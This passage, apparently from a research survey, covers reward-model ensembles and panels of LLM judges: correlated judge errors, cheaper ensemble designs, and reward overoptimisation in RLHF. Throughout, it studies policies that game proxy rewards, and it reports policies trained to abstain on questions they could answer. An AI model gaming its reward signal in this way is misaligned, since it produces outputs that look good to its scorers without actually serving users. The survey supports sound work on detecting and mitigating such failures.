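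In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models used as judges, drawn from seven families and including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between errors was 0.39. This made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

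| Test | Effective number of nine judges | Majority vote, % correct | Best single judge, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Of these tests, RewardBench is the closest to reward modelling, because the judges choose the better of two answers. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached 99.5 per cent on RewardBench. Established alternatives to majority voting closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between actual accuracy and such estimates, except for one unstable method that helped on one test and did harm on another. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

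The comparison with the best single judge is slightly unfair to the panel, since a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best. On the three sentence tests, the human majority is also an imperfect standard for ambiguous items, which inflates the measured correlation between the judges' errors. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the result, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed.

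Later measurements gave similar numbers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges counted as 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges on the same three sentence tasks. When measured by how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators, so the effective number depends on what the panel is meant to estimate. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check product labels for online shops, and found that 21 combinations of models and prompts counted as 2.6. That panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel with a low effective number can be useful.

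Combining model families reduces the correlation by an amount that varies between studies. In *SynthAVE* it was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. If each of two models accepts a share p of false claims, both accept the same one with probability

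p² + ρp(1 − p).

For p = 0.2, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving p to 0.1 with the correlation unchanged reduces it to 4.2 per cent. Making members more accurate can therefore help more than making them less correlated.

### A shared doubt that reached the policy

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced an error shared by a panel of judges into the policies trained on the panel's verdicts. They trained two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The judges had no reference answers, and the researchers made them strict enough to accept only 35 per cent of the untrained policy's answers.

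The judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. The policy correctly answered twelve such questions among the 750 used for training, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the policies abstained on 85 and 95 per cent of the held-out questions about former capitals that they had answered correctly before. Some of this loss came from strictness alone. When the researchers used an answer check with random rejections, adjusted so that policies abstained as often as those trained on single judges, the losses were 19 and 50 per cent.

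The vote failed because the judges often rejected the same correct answers. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. In runs with single judges, the policies could still name most of the capitals correctly once the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Accuracy and abstention rates over all questions were close to those of policies trained with random rejections, so a developer who monitored only those figures would have missed the loss.

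## Making ensembles cheaper and more varied

Using k reward models takes about k times the memory and computation of using one, and during reinforcement learning all k must score every answer the policy writes. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. A single model scored a batch of 32 answers in 0.38 seconds and took about one hour to train, while an ensemble of four took 1.54 seconds and about four hours. Ensembles whose members are pretrained separately, which worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, require far more computation.

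Most attempts to reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs let its members share parts, but members with more in common are more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Several heads on one network

A reward model's head is the final layer, which outputs the score. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three heads and used the lowest of their scores:

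r(x) = the minimum over i of w_i · F(x),

where F(x) is the network's internal state for a prompt and answer x, and w_i contains the weights of head i. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a head has only about 2,000 weights, so extra heads cost almost nothing. The heads start from different random values and train on the preference data together with the shared network.

The experiment resembled that of Coste and colleagues, with a policy and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Under PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell when the policy trained on a single ordinary reward model. It held up better with a three-head model, and about as well as with three complete reward models. The three-head model needed one pass over the preference data, while each complete model needed three.

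Three complete models are a fairly weak baseline. Ahmed and colleagues chose that number because they understood earlier work to have found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues had found that four members did noticeably better than three. The heads can also differ only in limited ways. The scores of heads i and j differ by (w_i − w_j) · F(x), so if the network represents a padded answer and an informative one in nearly the same way, every head will score the two alike, however many heads there are.

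### Adapters trained to differ

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter changes a network more deeply than a new head does, but still adds few parameters. It leaves a d × d weight matrix W fixed and adds a product BA to it, where B has size d × r, A has size r × d, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has about 66,000 parameters, while W has 16.8 million. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained five adapters for each reward model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this meant training 1.25 per cent of the parameters. Using adapters mainly reduces training compute and memory. Scoring an answer with all five still takes about five passes through the network, because each adapter changes the internal states from the early layers on.

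Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary adapters were too similar for their disagreement to be useful, so they trained the adapters to differ. They stacked the five adapters' A matrices into one matrix with 5r rows. Its rank is at most r if the adapters are identical, but can reach 5r if they are independent. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so they instead maximised the sum of the matrix's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For a matrix of rank m, this ratio is at most √m, which it reaches when all the non-zero singular values are equal. With r = 8, the ratio can therefore reach at most √8 ≈ 2.8 for five identical adapters and √40 ≈ 6.3 for five independent ones.

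The extra term, which trains the adapters to differ, made their disagreement more informative. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose steeply over the first 50 nats of KL divergence, which made it hard to tell good answers from over-optimised ones between 50 and 100 nats. With the extra term, disagreement rose gradually as KL divergence increased.

Variety alone did not prevent overoptimisation. The gold reward of a policy for summarising Reddit posts still fell during training on the varied adapters' mean score. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean eliminated the decline across four random seeds. The gold model had also labelled the training data for this task, so the test could not expose errors from human labels. On Anthropic's human preference data, the method achieved a higher gold reward than a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, but Zhai and colleagues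 did not report a comparison with five complete models. They also warned that the penalty can discourage good answers.

The added term makes the adapters' parameters differ, but the adapters may still make the same mistakes. All five train on the same preferences, so each can learn to score longer answers higher, even with different parameters.

### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) reduced the ensemble to a single model in *WARM*. They fine-tuned up to ten reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, the training settings and the checkpoint from which each one started. They then averaged the models' weights to produce one model that scores an answer in a single pass.

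This works because fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model leaves the weights close together. Let φ̄ be the average weights and φ̄ + δ_i the weights of member i. If δ_i is small, the member's score is approximately

r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · δ_i.

The δ_i, the differences between each member's weights and the average, add up to zero, so the mean of the members' scores is approximately r(φ̄), the score of the averaged model. In tests with pairs of reward models, averaging weights and averaging scores gave nearly the same accuracy on unfamiliar summaries. The method only works with members that share the same pretraining.

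The two kinds of averaging differed more when Ramé and colleagues reversed 25 per cent of the training labels. Averaging the weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and gave better accuracy on unfamiliar summaries. They explain this with a simplified two-layer model. If a share p of the training runs learns to use some feature of the answers, averaging scores multiplies that feature's contribution by p, and averaging weights multiplies it by p². A feature learned in 90 per cent of runs therefore counts about 20 times as much as one learned in 20 per cent when weights are averaged, but only 4.5 times as much when scores are averaged. Weight averaging thus suppresses features that few runs learn, but a mistake that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full effect.

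In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the score from a larger, separately pretrained reward model still rose and then fell during training. Averaging more models delayed the fall and raised the peak, although going from six models to ten delayed the fall without raising the peak. A policy trained with WARM beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4 per cent of comparisons. A PaLM language model judged these comparisons and had also labelled the reward models' training data, so this test too could miss errors in human labels. The conventional ensemble had only two members, to save computation. WARM with two members also did better than this ensemble, but the experiment does not show how WARM compares with a conventional ensemble of five.

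Averaging the weights also removes information about how much the members disagree. The merged model returns one score, so a developer cannot take the minimum, penalise the variance or send disputed answers to people. In the earlier comparison of aggregation rules, a merged model would give the suspect answer roughly its mean score, 1.4, above the sound answer's 1.2, and the developer could not tell from that score that one member's score differed from the rest. Keeping the separate members for such checks would bring back the computation that merging saves.

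### Merging experts

Fu and Xue's UMM-RM also ends as a single model, but its variety develops inside one network. They started from a language model and made eight copies, called experts, of each selected feed-forward layer. One expert processes every token, with a fixed weight of 0.75. For each token, a small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, and these share the remaining 0.25. After training the network on preferences, Fu and Xue merged each set of eight experts into one layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. They kept the first expert's weight at 0.75 and fitted the other weights on 1,000 preference pairs.

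The merged model scored answers as fast as an ordinary reward model and took about two hours to train. Without merging, scoring took 2.4 times as long. GPT-4.1 nano compared the answers of policies trained with PPO. The table shows the results for the version with six active experts against ensembles of four reward models and other methods.

| Rival policy | UMM-RM wins, % | Ties, % | UMM-RM loses, % |
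|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.4 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained on a single reward model | 36.4 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| Trained on an ensemble, mean | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
| Trained on an ensemble, minimum | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Trained on an ensemble, variance penalty | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

UMM-RM's lead over the mean of an ensemble is small, and with four active experts it lost to the mean more often (17.1 per cent) than it won (11.8 per cent). The policy also improved only modestly on its starting point. The reward models were weak. A single 1.1-billion-parameter model matched 44.6 per cent of human choices on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged model matched 57.6 per cent.

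UMM-RM reduced overoptimisation without preventing it. The gold reward of the policy trained against it declined after peaking, but stayed well above that of the policy trained against the single reward model. Merging may have removed some protection, because the gold reward generally kept rising throughout training against the unmerged version with six active experts. The results also depended on the weight of the always-active expert. When this weight was 0.1 instead of 0.75, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell.

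### Weighting different kinds of scorer

Ensembles can also gain variety by combining models that different developers built for different purposes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines 33 open reward models and prompted language models, called verifiers, to choose among answers to questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. The verifiers differ widely in accuracy, so a plain mean gives bad ones too much influence. Learning good weights normally takes many labelled answers.

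Weaver instead infers accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. It turns their scores into yes-or-no votes and drops uninformative verifiers. In a simplified case, half of the answers are right and verifier i votes correctly with probability a_i. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, the rate g_ij at which verifiers i and j agree satisfies

2g_ij − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of answers, 1 and 3 on 58 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 56 per cent. If all three beat guessing, their accuracies must be 90, 80 and 60 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives each vote a weight of log[a/(1 − a)], which is 2.2 for the best verifier and 0.4 for the worst. The full method fits all pairs of verifiers at once and allows different error rates on right and wrong answers. It uses labels for about 1 per cent of the data to estimate how many answers are right.

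Shared errors can distort this calculation. If verifier 2 were an exact copy of verifier 3, the two would always agree with each other and would each agree with verifier 1 on 58 per cent of answers. The formula would then give the two copies an accuracy of 100 per cent and verifier 1, the best verifier, only 58 per cent. One such pair has less influence among 33 verifiers, but correlated errors are common among language models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues observed that gains shrank as they added verifiers, and attributed this to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

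The table gives average accuracy on four tests, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Method of choice | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 |
| Mean of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Majority voting | 72.2 |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9 |

The 18.6-point gap between Weaver and the plain mean exaggerates the value of weighting, because the two methods used different sets of verifiers. When both used the same set, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

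Running every verifier on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. On one test, it kept 98.2 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for scoring by at least 97 per cent. Like WARM, however, it gives only a single score, which does not show how much the underlying models disagree. Weaver's choices improved as the number of candidate answers grew, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not train a policy against its scores. A policy trained this way could learn to write answers that the most heavily weighted verifiers overrate.

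### Ensembles for scoring steps

An ensemble can also label the steps used to train a PRM. *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of prompts. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each step of a solution under three prompts, which used different worked examples or told the model to reread the question. Tan and colleagues took the majority verdict over repeated attempts for each prompt, averaged the three verdicts into a label between 0 and 1, and trained one 7-billion-parameter PRM on the labels.

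Averaging the verdicts from different prompts improved the labels. On UniversalBench, a test that Tan and colleagues built to include long solutions, single prompts reached an F1 of 75.6 to 76.9, and the average reached 80.0. Reducing the combined verdict to right or wrong gave an F1 of 76.5, no better than the best single prompt, so the benefit came from recording partial disagreement.

The effect on the finished PRM is less clear. On ProcessBench, it scored 74.3 when its input included the correct final answer and 73.7 when it did not, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen PRM. On UniversalBench, it scored 74.5 and the Qwen PRM scored 65.6. Its training solutions came from five models, which may explain part of that lead. All the labels still came from one judging model, and changing the prompt may not remove that model's blind spots.

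AURORA also ends with a single PRM, so a policy trained against that PRM would not be trained against the ensemble. Tan and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results do not measure overoptimisation. A policy trained against several PRMs at once would get a different reward, and the designer would have to combine scores across both steps and models, in an order that affects the result. Suppose one PRM scores three steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Taking each PRM's minimum and then averaging gives 0.2. Averaging the two PRMs' scores at each step and then taking the minimum gives 0.55, which hides the fact that both PRMs reject the solution.

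Neither order helps if the PRMs share a weakness. For example, the Qwen PRM and an unsupervised PRM both rewarded responses that stopped after a sound opening.

### What each design saves and gives up

| Design | Passes to score an answer | Source of variety | Disagreement available | Evidence on overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several heads | 1 | Random starting values | Yes | Policy training, one small setting |
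| Varied adapters | About 5 | A training term that rewards difference | Yes | Policy training, two tasks |
| Averaged weights | 1 | Data order, settings and checkpoints | No | Policy training, one task |
| Merged experts | 1 | Experts that process different tokens | No | Policy training, small models |
| Weaver | Up to 33 | Different models and kinds of scorer | Yes, until distilled | Selection only |
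| AURORA | 1 | Prompts used for labelling | No | None |

The designs that need the least computing resources vary their members by making small changes to one pretrained model. In the Google experiments, this kind of variation left the members with the most errors in common. Weaver has the most varied members, but the evidence for it comes only from selecting responses, not from policy training. The four experiments that did train policies used models to judge the results, and none compared its design with an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

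### When caution may backfire

A developer who builds an ensemble from heads or adapters can still use a cautious aggregation rule. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution at an earlier stage can make reward hacking worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is held to its starting point. They then took the policies from three settings of β, trained them on the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K.

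They measured damage by dividing proxy reward and accuracy by their starting values, then taking the area between the two curves over the periods when proxy reward was higher. This area rose from 31.1 at the lowest β to 43.0 and then 145.8 at the highest. Average disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had grown more relative to its starting value than the proxy reward had. At the lowest β the gap reached about minus three million, presumably because the starting accuracy was close to zero. The strength of the KL penalty during later training also depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

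The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied and pushes them into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But the three policies' answers were almost equally varied, as measured by entropy, and the answers at high β were closer to the reward models' training data. In the derivation in the paper's appendix, entropy even rises with β.

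The experiment also provides little evidence about cautious ensembles, because every policy trained on the mean score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports that discounting rewards to account for disagreement reduced hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, but those tasks are very different from language tasks. The comparison by Zhai and colleagues is more relevant, because they changed the aggregation rule while keeping the same kind of ensemble. Penalising disagreement prevented a decline that occurred when they used the mean.
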